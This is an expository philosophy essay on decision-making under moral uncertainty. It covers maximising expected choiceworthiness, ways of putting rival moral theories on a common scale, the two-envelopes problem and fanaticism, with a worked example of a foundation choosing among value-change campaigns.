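One argument for treating moral and empirical uncertainty alike is that people don't use one decision theory for the weather and another for elections, so a special theory for morality needs a justification. One possible justification is that basic moral truths, unlike the weather, couldn't have been otherwise, which makes it odd to speak of the chance that one of them holds. MacAskill and Ord reply that the same is true of mathematics. The thousandth digit of π is fixed, but someone who hasn't worked it out should be willing to pay up to $1 for a bet that returns $10 if it is a 7.

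People also may not know which kind of uncertainty they have. In another of their examples, Sophie is certain that she shouldn't eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If the two doubts called for different decisions, it could be worth spending a great deal to find out which she had before ordering dinner, which seems bizarre. Doubts about whether a computer program matters morally can be just as hard to classify.

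Brian Weatherson, who rejects the whole project, objects that the reasoning looks wrong when only a person's own interests are involved. In his example, Bob could visit an art gallery on his way home. Bob knows he won't enjoy the art, but thinks it possible, though unlikely, that appreciating beauty is good for him anyway. The visit is assumed to have no downside, so under MEC Bob should go, yet walking straight home doesn't seem to be a mistake.

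MacAskill and Ord doubt that Bob would give up nothing by visiting, since he could spend the time on something he enjoys. They think that if he had two equally long routes home, he should take the one past great buildings. They also describe Charlie, who believes that only pleasure makes a life go well but isn't certain. Someone offers him a machine that would give him a slightly more pleasant life made up of illusions. Plugging in would be too risky, even if Charlie's view happens to be right, because real friendship and achievement might matter too. In *Recklessness and Uncertainty*, Field also uses Jackson cases to argue that the apparent differences between moral and factual uncertainty can be explained away.

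### Does MEC demand too much?

The philosopher Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries must give a large part of their income to the very poor. Few people can be certain that he is wrong, and everyone agrees that giving is permissible. Keeping the money therefore seems to carry a moral risk that giving does not. If so, MEC would require large donations from anyone who is not certain he is wrong, and critics take that as a reason to reject MEC.

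Part of the reply is the earlier warning against counting the same objection twice. MacAskill and Ord add that the argument leaves out the possibility that giving is a mistake. If Singer is wrong, a person may have better reason to spend the money on herself and her family. Whether she should give then depends on her credence in each view and the stakes under each.

MacAskill and Ord estimate the stakes using $3,400, which was roughly the cost of doing as much good as saving a poor child's life. Most people would think it wrong to refuse to spend that much to save a child from drowning, and MacAskill and Ord think this holds even if the money only prevented a one-in-ten chance of drowning. They are much less sure about one in a hundred. This suggests that the loss from keeping the money if Singer is right is between 10 and 100 times the loss from giving it away if he is wrong. Someone with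 at least 10% credence in Singer's view should then give, while someone with less than about 1% may keep the money. These intuitions are rough, but they show that slight doubt about whether it is permissible to keep the money isn't enough to require giving it away. In *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2019) similarly argues that philosophers have drawn practical lessons from moral uncertainty too simplistically.

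In the foundation's table, the campaign scores −2 on the human-centred view, so something is lost if neglected beings don't matter. Funders could overlook this loss if they took the same shortcut with wider concern and assumed that the campaign is vital if the beings matter and harmless if they don't. The −2 lowers the campaign's average by only one point, but the average would no longer be positive if the human-centred score fell to −24. The staff therefore need to know how bad the campaign would be for people, as well as whether the beings might matter.

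A related worry is that MEC ignores the difference between what people must do and what is good but optional. MacAskill and Ord reply that, on the most popular kind of account, an act is good but optional because of some further feature, such as the praise it deserves. That feature doesn't change the act's choiceworthiness, so MEC can ignore it.

### Theories without scores, and a proposed remedy

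Some moral outlooks don't provide the numbers that the formula needs. The Ten Commandments require people to remember the Sabbath and forbid them to covet, but they don't rank these breaches or specify how much worse one breach is than another. MacAskill and Ord concede that MEC can't include such a theory. For theories that only rank options, they suggest a voting method instead.

Makins thinks that this retreat is unnecessary. He traces three problems to a single cause. Some theories have no scores, the scores of different theories may not be comparable, and a theory that posits huge differences can swamp the others even if it is very improbable. All three arise because MEC takes its scores from the moral theories. Ordinary decision theory takes them from the preferences of the person who is choosing. He therefore replaces each theory's score with the strength of that person's desire for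 the option, all things considered, on the supposition that the theory is true:

ED(A) = Σ P(Tᵢ) · d(A | Tᵢ)

Someone deciding whether to tell a friend the painful truth about the friend's singing might have some credence in an absolute ban on lying, which doesn't assign numerical values to her options. She can still ask how much she would want to be honest if the ban were correct. Her answers under different theories all measure how strongly she would want something, so they share a scale. The strength of her desires also needn't be proportional to the stakes under each theory, so a theory with astronomical stakes won't necessarily determine her choice.

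This could reverse the foundation's ranking. Suppose the staff would care about total utilitarianism's gains only half as much as the table implies, even if the theory were true. Halving that column gives averages of 9.5 for reflection, 8 for wider concern and 1 for the doctrine.

Richard Bradley doubts that anyone can compare a desire held on one supposition with a desire held on another. Makins replies that people do this routinely, as when someone wants to go to the beach if it is sunny but not if it rains. Makins also considers the view that judging an act to be right necessarily gives a person an overriding motive to do it, in which case a high-stakes theory would dominate her desires as well. He answers that anyone who holds this view has little reason to object when the possibility that a high-stakes theory is true determines what to do.

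The remedy helps most when people care about other things besides morality. Someone who wants only to do what is right will, when she supposes a theory is true, want each option as strongly as that theory supports it, so the enormous stakes return. If the theory doesn't assign numbers to the options, she also has little to guide her in choosing those numbers. MacAskill and colleagues have such a person in mind, since they define the appropriate choice as the one that a rational and morally conscientious person would make. Makins replies that real people are conscientious to varying degrees, and that caring less about morality may be a moral failing without being irrational. That defence is reasonable for someone spending her own lottery winnings, but weaker for a foundation that wants to change a whole society's values, because the people affected have no reason to accept a ranking that depends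 on how much its staff care about doing right.

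## Putting theories on a common scale

The doctrine came first under MEC because the foundation treated a point as worth the same in every column. Suppose instead that a human-centred point is worth k points on the other two views. The doctrine then averages 30 − 12 − 2k, or 18 − 2k, and reflection averages 9 + 2 + 3k, or 11 + 3k. The two are equal when k is 1.4, and reflection comes first when k is higher.

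The human-centred theory does not itself determine k. If a function CW represents a theory's judgements, so does a · CW + b, for any positive a and any b. The theory's scores therefore have no fixed unit or zero. Under MEC, the choice of a can change the ranking, but the choice of b never does. Carr, in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, likens averaging such scores across theories to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius.

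Some rules need a shared zero as well as a shared unit. *Rationality and Moral Risk* (Tarsney 2017) describes a risk-averse person who divides her credence equally between two theories. Option P is 5 units better than option O on one theory and 5 units worse on the other. If O has the same value on both theories, O is the safe choice. But if O is worth 10 units more on the theory that favours it than on the other, P has the same value on both and is the safe choice. The earlier calculation with Lara Buchak's cautious rule therefore had to assume that doing nothing is equally good on all three theories, which the plain average doesn't require.

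### Fixed anchor outcomes

A simple way to get a shared unit is to pick two outcomes and assume that the distance between them is the same on every theory. If L is the worse outcome and H the better one, the rescaled value of a future F on theory i is

vᵢ(F) = (CWᵢ(F) − CWᵢ(L)) / (CWᵢ(H) − CWᵢ(L))

The running example already does this with extinction and the best feasible future, so counting points equally means assuming that the gap between them matters equally on all three theories.

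The choice of anchors can determine which theory prevails in almost every decision. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, consider someone who thinks average utilitarianism much more likely than total utilitarianism. Suppose she assumes the two theories agree about worlds with one inhabitant, where an extra unit of happiness adds 1 to both the total and the average. In a world of eight billion people, an extra unit for one person still adds 1 to the total but only an eight-billionth to the average. Total utilitarianism would then determine almost every real choice that affects population size. If she instead assumes the theories agree about worlds with 10^100 inhabitants, average utilitarianism would determine almost all of these choices.

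### Equal range and equal variance

Another approach is to look at how widely each theory's scores are spread and make the spreads equal. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000 that the best available option should count as equally right on every theory, and likewise the worst. The analyst therefore divides each theory's scores by their range:

score′ᵢ(A) = CWᵢ(A) / (max CWᵢ − min CWᵢ)

The ranges in the foundation's table are 100, 90 and 10. Reflection's weighted average is 0.3 × 30/100 + 0.2 × 10/90 + 0.5 × 6/10, which is 0.41.

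Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors prefer to equalise the variance, the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. That means dividing by the standard deviation σᵢ, which is the square root of the variance:

score′ᵢ(A) = CWᵢ(A) / σᵢ

The standard deviations are 37.7, 33.5 and 3.7. The columns below use different units, so only the order within each column matters.

| Intervention | Points counted equally | Equal range | Equal variance |
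|---|---|---|---|
| One doctrine | 16 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| Reflection | 14 | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| Wider concern | 11 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| No intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both rules make a human-centred point worth about ten utilitarian points. Reflection then ranks first by a wide margin, and the doctrine falls from first place to last, below doing nothing.

Equalising the range ignores everything between the best and worst options, which is a serious flaw. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a woman with 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1% credence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong and nearly everything else is fine. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. If both theories have the same range over all possible options, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory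 as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one. On this approach, she should tell the truth even if her credence in the absolutist theory is only 0.000001%.

Equalising the theories' variance reduces this imbalance. For example, two theories might each score a thousand options from 0 to 1. The first gives half the options 0 and half 1, for a standard deviation of 0.5. The second gives one option 0, one option 1 and the rest 0.5, for a standard deviation of about 0.022. Equalising the variance therefore multiplies the gaps between the second theory's scores by about 22, relative to those between the first's.

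One alternative statistic is the distance between the best score and the mean, which the philosopher Andrew Sepielli offered to show that Lockhart's choice was arbitrary. Equalising this distance can give different weights to theories that differ only in direction. Suppose nine options score 0 and one scores −10 under one theory, while nine score 0 and one scores 10 under another. The best score is 1 above the mean under the first theory and 9 above it under the second, so equalising the distances would give the first theory nine times the weight of the second.

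Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give two formal arguments for variance. Both start from a principle of equal say, under which theories with equal credence should have equal influence over a person's decisions.

One argument for equalizing variances is based on measuring a theory's influence by its distance from indifference. A theory's scores for two options can be plotted as a point on a graph. A theory that scores them −4 and 1 is about 3.5 units from the nearest theory that scores both the same, while one that scores them 3 and 4 is only about 0.7 units away. For any fixed number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's scores, so equal distances mean equal variances. The argument depends on measuring distance in a straight line, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that this isn't obviously the right measure. If distance is instead the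 largest change needed in any one score, the same reasoning supports Lockhart's range.

The other argument borrows from the study of elections. It starts from how much a person's choices can be expected to improve, by a theory's standards, when she gains a little credence in that theory. Assuming almost nothing is known about her other credences, the expected improvement is the same for every theory only if the theories' variances are equal. If only the chance of changing her choice counts, and not the size of the improvement, the theories must instead be equal in a different measure of spread, the average gap between pairs of options. Variance is the only measure that both arguments can support.

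It is less clear that theories should have equal influence. A theory can't be treated unfairly as a person can, and if more really is at stake on one theory than on another, rescaling hides that difference. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal influence affects how theories truly compare. Their method may still be useful as a compromise when no true comparison exists. MacAskill and colleagues add that if two theories are already comparable, the analyst should rescale them as a group, since rescaling each separately would destroy the comparison.

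### How the list of options changes the result

The foundation's rescaled scores depend on which options are in the table. Suppose a fifth proposal is added, a campaign to put animals' interests ahead of people's. It scores −150 on the human-centred view and 0 on the other two, where its gains and losses cancel. Nobody would fund it, but it widens the human-centred range from 10 to 156, which shrinks the rescaled gaps between the other options on that theory. The doctrine returns to first place, with 0.15 to reflection's 0.13 by range and 0.38 to 0.36 by variance. A staff member who wanted the doctrine to win could submit the fifth proposal for that reason.

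Rescaling the theories for each choice can also make a person's choices form a cycle. When there are only two options, the method gives every theory that isn't indifferent the same gap between them, so it always picks the option backed by theories with more total credence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues construct a case in which a person has 70% credence in theories that rank B above A, 70% in theories that rank C above B, and 60% in theories that rank A above C. The method therefore picks B over A, C over B, and A over C. Ursula faced the same kind of cycle under My Favourite Option.

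They therefore recommend equalising the variance across all the choices a person might face, weighted by how likely each would have seemed to her before she had any evidence. This keeps the exchange rate between theories constant and allows a decision about whether to lie to matter a great deal on a Kantian view and little on a utilitarian one. But nobody can list every possible choice, and the foundation cannot know where its four options fall in the whole distribution. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this because they offer the method as a standard of what is correct, not as a procedure to follow.

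Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, proposes a rule that is easier to apply. Each theory distributes the same total, s, over the available options:

score′(x) = c(x) · s / Σ c(i)

Here c(x) is option x's original score, which can't be negative, and the sum runs over all the options. The formula is meant to give theories equal influence while letting the gaps grow or shrink with the stakes. If the staff shift each column so that its lowest score is 0 and set s at 1, reflection gets 0.44, the doctrine 0.20, and wider concern and no intervention about 0.18 each.

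But the result depends on the shift. Adding 1,000 to every human-centred score leaves that theory's judgements unchanged, but each option would then receive almost exactly a quarter of the theory's total. The theory would have almost no influence, and the doctrine would win.

### Comparing theories by their content

Statistical methods compare theories using only the numbers each one assigns, not what the theory is about. But the content sometimes makes a comparison obvious, as with utilitarianism and the variant that ignores Richard Nixon. Tarsney considers two theories, one that values only pleasure and one that also values other things, such as beauty. It is natural to assume that a unit of pleasure is worth the same on both.

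This could make the foundation's human-centred points worth much less. Suppose the human-centred view is simply utilitarianism for humans, so that a person's happiness counts equally on both theories, and that the best feasible future contains a thousand times as much welfare on the total utilitarian view because most of it belongs to digital minds. On each theory, a point is a ten-thousandth of the gap between extinction and that future, so a human-centred point is worth only a thousandth of a utilitarian one. If the suffering-focused column stays the same, the doctrine averages 18, wider concern 12 and reflection 11. Reflection therefore comes third, although it is far ahead when the theories are scaled by range or variance.

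A defender of human-centred ethics could object that people have a special importance that utilitarians miss, in which case she and the utilitarian don't agree about humans after all. MacAskill and colleagues describe the same difficulty with prioritarianism, whose exchange rate with utilitarianism depends on where the two theories are assumed to agree. Prioritarianism could match utilitarianism on the value of helping the well off and give more weight to the badly off, or match it on the badly off and give less weight to the well off.

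Sepielli once suggested a way to compare theories that doesn't require them to share any subject matter. If two theories agree about the relative sizes of the gaps among three options, the analyst can treat each gap as having the same absolute size on both theories. But the theories might agree in this way about more than one set of options. Suppose that on both theories B is halfway between A and C, and E is halfway between D and F. If the gap from D to F is ten times the gap from A to C on one theory and a hundred times on the other, the two sets give exchange rates between the theories that differ by a factor of ten.

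### Three utilitarian views of the future

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a case where the choice of method determines what kind of future to aim for. They imagine someone who divides her credence equally among three utilitarian views. The first puts no limit on how good or bad the world can be, the second limits both, and the third limits only how good it can be.

One of the four outcomes they compare is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and happy lives, mostly without suffering or war. On the unbounded view, it is worth almost nothing compared with the best feasible future, which could fill billions of galaxies.

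| Outcome | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

She must choose between a safety-focused option and an upside-focused one.

| Option | Best feasible future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Worst feasible future |
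|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Upside-focused | 0.70 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Counting the scores in the first table equally makes extinction and the best feasible future the anchors. The safety-focused option is then worth about 0.05 on the unbounded view and 0.77 on each of the other two, an average of 0.53. The upside-focused option is worth 0.6 on two of the views, but on the view with no lower limit it is worth 0.7 − 0.1 × 10,000, or −999.3. Its average is therefore about −333, which makes it look far worse than extinction.

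Setting the distance between the worst and best feasible futures to be the same on every view reverses the ranking. This divides the scores on the first two views by 2 and those on the third by 10,001. With extinction still at 0, the safety-focused option averages 0.14 and the upside-focused option 0.17.

To put theories on a common scale using variance, Moorhouse and MacAskill have to assume how likely different outcomes were before any evidence came in. Under their assumptions, the two options are nearly equal, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead.

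They also compare the views in pairs. The unbounded view and the view with only an upper limit treat bad things the same way, with harm adding up without limit, so the worst future should be equally bad on both. This requires multiplying the unbounded scores by 10,000. The upper limit is set for the same reasons on both bounded views, so the best future should be equally good on both. With these adjustments, the upside-focused option averages about 1,667 and the safety-focused option about 167.

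Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the methods that anchor the scale to the best or worst feasible future, because of how discoveries in astronomy would affect the scores. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On the unbounded view, this made the best feasible future vastly better, but a project of known size, such as one that would create a million happy lives, was worth as much as before. Holding the best feasible future at 1 would therefore have cut the project's score on the unbounded view to less than a billionth of what it had been, while barely changing its score on a bounded view. It seems absurd that discovering a larger universe should make the unbounded view irrelevant to such a project. The objection also applies to the running example, which uses the best feasible future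 as an anchor.

They tentatively draw two conclusions. First, on the most plausible methods, variance and pairwise comparison, the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is larger on the unbounded view than on either bounded view. When all the options are better than extinction, the unbounded view should therefore have the most influence, so a future that merely seems wonderful may fall far short of the best. Second, plausible methods disagree about which option to choose, because some are sensitive to both extreme gains and extreme losses, while others are far more sensitive to losses.

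They also note an objection to the first conclusion. Before learning anything about the world, someone with an unbounded view would most want influence in worlds where she could create far more value than is possible in this one, perhaps an infinite amount. If influence is divided at that point, the unbounded view should get very little of it in this world.

### The two-envelopes problem

The choice of unit can matter even when only one moral question is in dispute. Suppose a digital mind is worth either 0.1 humans or 10 humans, with even odds. Its expected worth is then (0.1 + 10) / 2, or 5.05 humans. But a human is worth either 10 or 0.1 digital minds, so a human's expected worth is also 5.05 digital minds. Someone who can save only one should save the digital mind if she counts in humans, and the human if she counts in digital minds.

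The puzzle resembles one about two sealed envelopes, each of which seems to be worth more than the other. The two calculations disagree because they hold different things fixed. Let h₁ be the value of a human if a digital mind is worth 0.1 humans, and h₂ the value of a human if it is worth 10. The ratio of the mind's expected value to the human's is then

(0.1h₁ + 10h₂) / (h₁ + h₂)

If a human has the same value on both hypotheses, the ratio is 5.05. If instead the digital mind has the same value on both, h₁ is a hundred times h₂ and the ratio falls to about 0.2. If h₁ is ten times h₂, the two beings are worth the same. Even odds and the numbers 0.1 and 10 therefore don't settle whom to save.

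St. Jules (2024), in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, argues for holding human welfare fixed. People understand the value of welfare through their own experiences, which they value directly, but they don't know how the experiences of animals or artificial systems compare. On this approach, a digital mind is worth 5.05 humans, and other beings generally get more priority than they would if their own welfare were the unit.

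That is persuasive when the doubt is about what a digital mind feels, but less so when the hypotheses disagree about what makes any life valuable. If only pleasure matters on one view and only rational agency matters on another, human lives are valuable for different reasons on each, so there is no shared human unit to hold fixed.

The problem also affects practical work on animals. Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, asks whether it undermines Rethink Priorities' attempt to compare different species' capacity for welfare. Brian Tomasik, in *two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, considers the possibility that moral weight grows with the number of neurons. If an insect's value is the unit, even a small chance of this can make humans overwhelmingly important, and more so if weight grows faster than the number of neurons.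 On the most extreme versions of this view, a person with 0.00001% more neurons than everyone else would matter more than the rest of humanity combined.

### Do the comparisons have any basis?

Some philosophers, including Gustafsson and Torpman, deny that such comparisons are ever possible, and John Broome thinks they almost never are. One of the sceptics' arguments is that even natural comparisons lead to absurd results. Brian Hedden imagines a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If average happiness starts at 1 unit, the total rises by 6 billion units and the average falls by half a unit. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, someone should support the policy unless she thinks average utilitarianism is at least 12 billion times as likely as total utilitarianism.

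MacAskill and colleagues reply that examples like this show only that some comparisons fail, while others seem perfectly clear. If animals have the same rights as humans, killing them is a much more serious wrong than it is if they don't. People also compare moral views in ordinary speech, as when someone says that Laura used to think stealing from big companies was mildly wrong and now finds it outrageous. A sceptic could answer that this remark means only that stealing has moved down Laura's moral ranking of acts, which doesn't require a common unit.

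The sceptics' most general argument is that a theory consists only of a ranking of options and gambles, which leaves its unit arbitrary. In his 2014 dissertation, MacAskill rejected that premise and defended a universal scale. As Carr explains his view, choiceworthiness resembles electric charge. The choice to measure charge in coulombs or some other unit is arbitrary, but one object really does have more charge than another. Similarly, there would be a fact about how much choiceworthiness an option has on each theory, whatever numbers people use.

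A universal scale allows for amplified theories, which rank options the same way as another theory but on which everything matters more. Such theories could change the foundation's decision. Suppose the staff split their credence of 0.5 in the human-centred view equally between the original and a version on which everything matters twice as much. The view's scores are then multiplied by 1.5 on average, and reflection beats the doctrine by 15.5 to 15. But the two versions recommend the same thing in every situation, so it is hard to see what evidence could favour one over the other. The universal scale explains how a comparison between theories could be true, but it doesn't help anyone find out which comparisons are true.

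Carr prefers to do without complete theories. The staff would consider hypotheses about how choiceworthy each option is, such as "acceptable but nothing to applaud" or "downright monstrous", and define these by comparison with one another. They would not need to match theories, but they would still have to judge how far apart the descriptions are. People with different moral outlooks may find that as hard to agree on as an exchange rate between theories.

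Carr also shows how to use a range of exchange rates when two theories are only roughly comparable. Suppose a human-centred point is worth between 1 and 3 points on the other views, and there is no fact about which rate in that range is correct. The doctrine averages 16 at the low end of the range and 12 at the high end, reflection 14 and 20, and wider concern 11 and 9. One rule permits any option that is best at some rate within the range, which allows the doctrine and reflection but not wider concern. A more cautious rule is to choose the option whose lowest average is highest, which is reflection, with 14 to the doctrine's 12.

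If the sceptics are right and any exchange rate is as good as any other, the permissive rule excludes only doing nothing, which is worse than reflection on all three theories. The doctrine is best if utilitarian points count for enough, reflection if human-centred points do, and wider concern if suffering-focused points do. To narrow the choice further without an exchange rate, the staff would need a method that doesn't compare points across theories, such as a vote or a bargain.

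## When an improbable theory decides the ranking

Every theory in the foundation's table so far has a credence of at least 0.2. Suppose the staff add a fourth, far stranger theory, on which the interests of digital minds matter vastly more than those of any biological creature. On this theory, wider concern would prevent an immense wrong, and reflection would make people somewhat more likely to notice it. The doctrine would be a disaster, because its converts would copy, edit and delete minds whenever that raised total happiness. The staff give the theory a credence of 0.001 and scale the other three credences down by 0.1% to make room. As in the original calculation, a point counts equally on every theory.

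| Intervention | Average on the first three theories | Score on the digital-minds theory | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider concern | 11 | 50,000 | 61 |
| Reflection | 14 | 1,000 | 15 |
| No intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One doctrine | 16 | −20,000 | −4 |

The staff are 99.9% sure that the new theory is false, but the ranking of the four options is now exactly the one that theory gives.

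A short calculation gives the credence at which this kind of takeover begins. Suppose option A leads option B by d points on the average of the old theories, while B is better by D points on the new one. If the new theory has credence p, B comes out ahead when pD > (1 − p)d, which means

p > d / (d + D)

The doctrine originally led wider concern by 5 points, and the digital-minds theory favours wider concern by 70,000. Wider concern therefore takes the lead once p passes 5/70,005, or about 1 in 14,000. If the new theory's scores were a thousand times larger, a credence of 1 in 14 million would be enough. Under MEC, a theory with any credence above zero can settle the ranking if the stakes are high enough, a problem philosophers call fanaticism.

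*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) defines a group of theories as dominant if the combined ranking matches the group's own, but the remaining theories alone would have produced a different one. A method is k-fanatical if, whatever theories and options a person starts with, one can add a dominant group with a total credence of at most k. A method that is k-fanatical for every k, however small, is "Pascalian", after Pascal's argument for betting on God's existence. The paper proves that MEC is Pascalian, since one can always add a theory with gaps between the options large enough to outweigh everything else. In the foundation's table, the digital-minds theory becomes dominant at a credence of about 1 in 1,250, when the doctrine drops below doing nothing.

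Under this definition, an improbable theory can affect the ranking without making the method fanatical. If two equally probable theories favor opposite options equally strongly, a third with a credence of 0.01 can reasonably break the tie. MEC is fanatical because an improbable theory can decide the ranking no matter how strongly the others agree.

### Why lasting changes are exposed

On a theory that counts value linearly, a thousand equally happy lives are worth a thousand times as much as one, so the theory's score for a value change grows with the number of beings the change affects and how long it lasts. Suppose the digital-minds theory is linear, and the staff learn that wider concern and the doctrine would each affect ten times as many minds and last ten times as long as the staff had assumed. If the other theories' scores stay the same, the takeover point falls from 1 in 14,000 to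 1 in 1.4 million.

Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect about 10^22 stars. If a campaign shaped the values of a civilisation that settled all of them, and the benefit were a millionth of a point per star, the total would be 10^16 points. The staff would have to discount this heavily, because a campaign run today is very unlikely to have such an effect. But dividing it by a billion would still leave 10 million points.

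### Scenarios with higher stakes

Stakes can also affect a decision when none of the credences is tiny. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill consider how far different beings would come to accept the correct moral view, and act on it, if they could reflect in good conditions. There might be almost no convergence, humans might converge with each other but not with aliens or AIs, or a fairly high fraction of humans, aliens and AIs might all converge.

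They find the human-only scenario less plausible than the other two. If the best futures are a narrow target, shared human preferences are probably too weak to lead everyone there. Something about the world itself would have to draw people towards the right view, and it would presumably draw other beings too.

If there is no convergence, the obvious strategy is to seek power for one's own values. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone with a billionth of the world's power. By her standards, the future is on track to be a hundred-millionth as good as it would be if she had all the power. Increasing her power a hundredfold would raise the future's value by about a millionth of that maximum. With broad convergence, they suppose that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and would then achieve 10% of the best possible value. They think a person who devoted her life to the problem could raise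 the chance of survival by more than one part in a hundred thousand, which would do more good than seeking power would without convergence. They therefore recommend acting mostly as if convergence will be broad.

By the same reasoning, the foundation should give extra weight to futures in which reflection works and less to those in which each group must fight for its own doctrine. But the essay acknowledges an exception for anyone who could multiply their power enormously. The argument also assumes that a given fraction of the best future is equally valuable in both scenarios. MacAskill says he would care more about what happens if convergence is broad, though the essay calls this reason for the extra weight much more debatable.

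### Domination by extreme disvalue

Huge negative scores can decide a ranking in the same way. In an example from Szabo and colleagues, a firefighting robot has time to enter only one of two rooms. The room on the right holds one collapsed person, and the room on the left has an even chance of holding four people. On a utilitarian theory with credence 0.99, going left scores −1 and going right scores −2. On a theory of absolute duties with credence 0.01, going left means abandoning a visible victim and scores −10,000, while going right scores −1,000. The credence-weighted averages are about −101 for going left and −12 for going right, so the robot goes right.

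Extreme scores in opposite directions can cancel out, but the ranking then depends on differences in credence too small for anyone to estimate. Suppose the staff add a fifth theory, on which wider concern scores −50,000 because it leads people to create digital minds that suffer, and the other options score 0. If the fourth and fifth theories each have a credence of 0.001, reflection leads wider concern by 15 to 11. If the fifth theory's credence is 0.0009 instead, wider concern leads by 16 to 15.

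Caution makes it easier for an improbable theory to dominate the ranking by assigning an option huge disvalue. Under Lara Buchak's rule with squared probabilities, adding the digital-minds theory to the original table raises the score of wider concern only from 3.9 to 4.0, because the rule gives less weight to small chances of huge gains. But adding the theory lowers the doctrine's score from −14.8 to −54.8, twice the drop under a plain average.

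Threats are another possible source of extreme disvalue. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. On views that weigh bad things more heavily than good ones, most of the future's value could be lost if people spent even a small share of resources on carrying out such threats. A campaign for wider moral concern might give extortionists more ways to threaten people. The campaign's score on a suffering-focused theory could then depend on a remote possibility that the staff never considered.

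### Infinite value

Some theories seem to involve infinite stakes. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% confident in utilitarianism, on which lying scores 9.99, and has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which nothing could justify a lie. If lying scores minus infinity on the absolutist theory, its credence-weighted average is also minus infinity, and would be if Doug had any credence above zero in that theory.

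But Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which it is infinitely wrong to let the ten people die. More generally, any option has some chance of being infinitely right and some of being infinitely wrong, so its average is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues admit that this "simply breaks MEC". If the foundation used MEC, it couldn't rank any of its options, including doing nothing.

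One repair is to subtract each option's probability of infinite disvalue from its probability of infinite value, and choose the option with the highest result. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, objects that this rule ignores all finite goods and harms. A person following it would give up a guaranteed, astronomically large good and accept almost certain suffering on an enormous scale for a tiny increase in the chance of infinite value. Another repair uses surreal numbers, which extend ordinary arithmetic to infinite quantities and so make the averages well defined. But a thousandth of an infinite quantity is still more than any finite one, so the theory with infinite stakes continues to decide the ranking.

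MacAskill and colleagues offer two ways to limit absolutism's influence. One is to treat it as only ranking the options and include it through a voting method. The other is to assume that utilitarianism and absolutism agree about how bad it is to lie, instead of how good it is to save a life. Saving a life is then infinitely more important on utilitarianism than on absolutism. Doug should lie if his credence in this version of utilitarianism is at least about a hundredth of his credence in absolutism. Lying is the sensible answer, but he reaches it by weighing one extreme theory against another, while the ordinary version of utilitarianism has no influence.

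### A cost for every way out

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, explain why every reply to fanaticism has a drawback. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and reduces the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years, but its chance of working is less than 1 in 10^21, and the person almost certainly dies that night.

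Each swap looks like an improvement, yet the last ticket looks much worse than the first. Someone who makes every swap and stands by the result is reckless, because she would give up any guaranteed payoff for a tiny chance of a large enough one. Someone who refuses a swap is timid, because she turns down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other option is to deny that "better than" is transitive, and say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first.

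Uncertainty makes recklessness harder to avoid. Suppose a person ranks simple gambles by expected utility, and so does every theory she takes seriously. Suppose also that she prefers one gamble to another whenever it is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that her own utility function is then a weighted sum of the theories' functions:

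u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

All the weights are positive, so if any theory's function has no upper limit, hers has none either. She will be reckless even if she is nearly certain that value is bounded. The proof holds for any exchange rate between theories, so finding a better one would not solve the problem.

### Accepting the result

The foundation could fund wider concern. In *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues that people who are unsure about fanaticism should act like fanatics. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that value has an upper limit and that it has none. Deal A gives 50,000 units of value if there is a limit. Deal B gives 10 billion units if there isn't. Deal C gives one chance in 10^100 of infinite value if there isn't. B seems better than A, because it is just as likely to deliver and gives far more value. C is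 better than B for anyone who maximises expected value when there is no limit, so C is better than A.

The commenter Michael O'Connor replies that value isn't a countable commodity like apples, so A and B have no common unit. Bentham's Bulldog answers that they don't need one, as long as some outcomes on one theory are clearly better than some outcomes on another. But that is still an intertheoretic comparison, and the case of total and average utilitarianism shows that the exchange rate can depend enormously on which outcomes one assumes the theories agree about.

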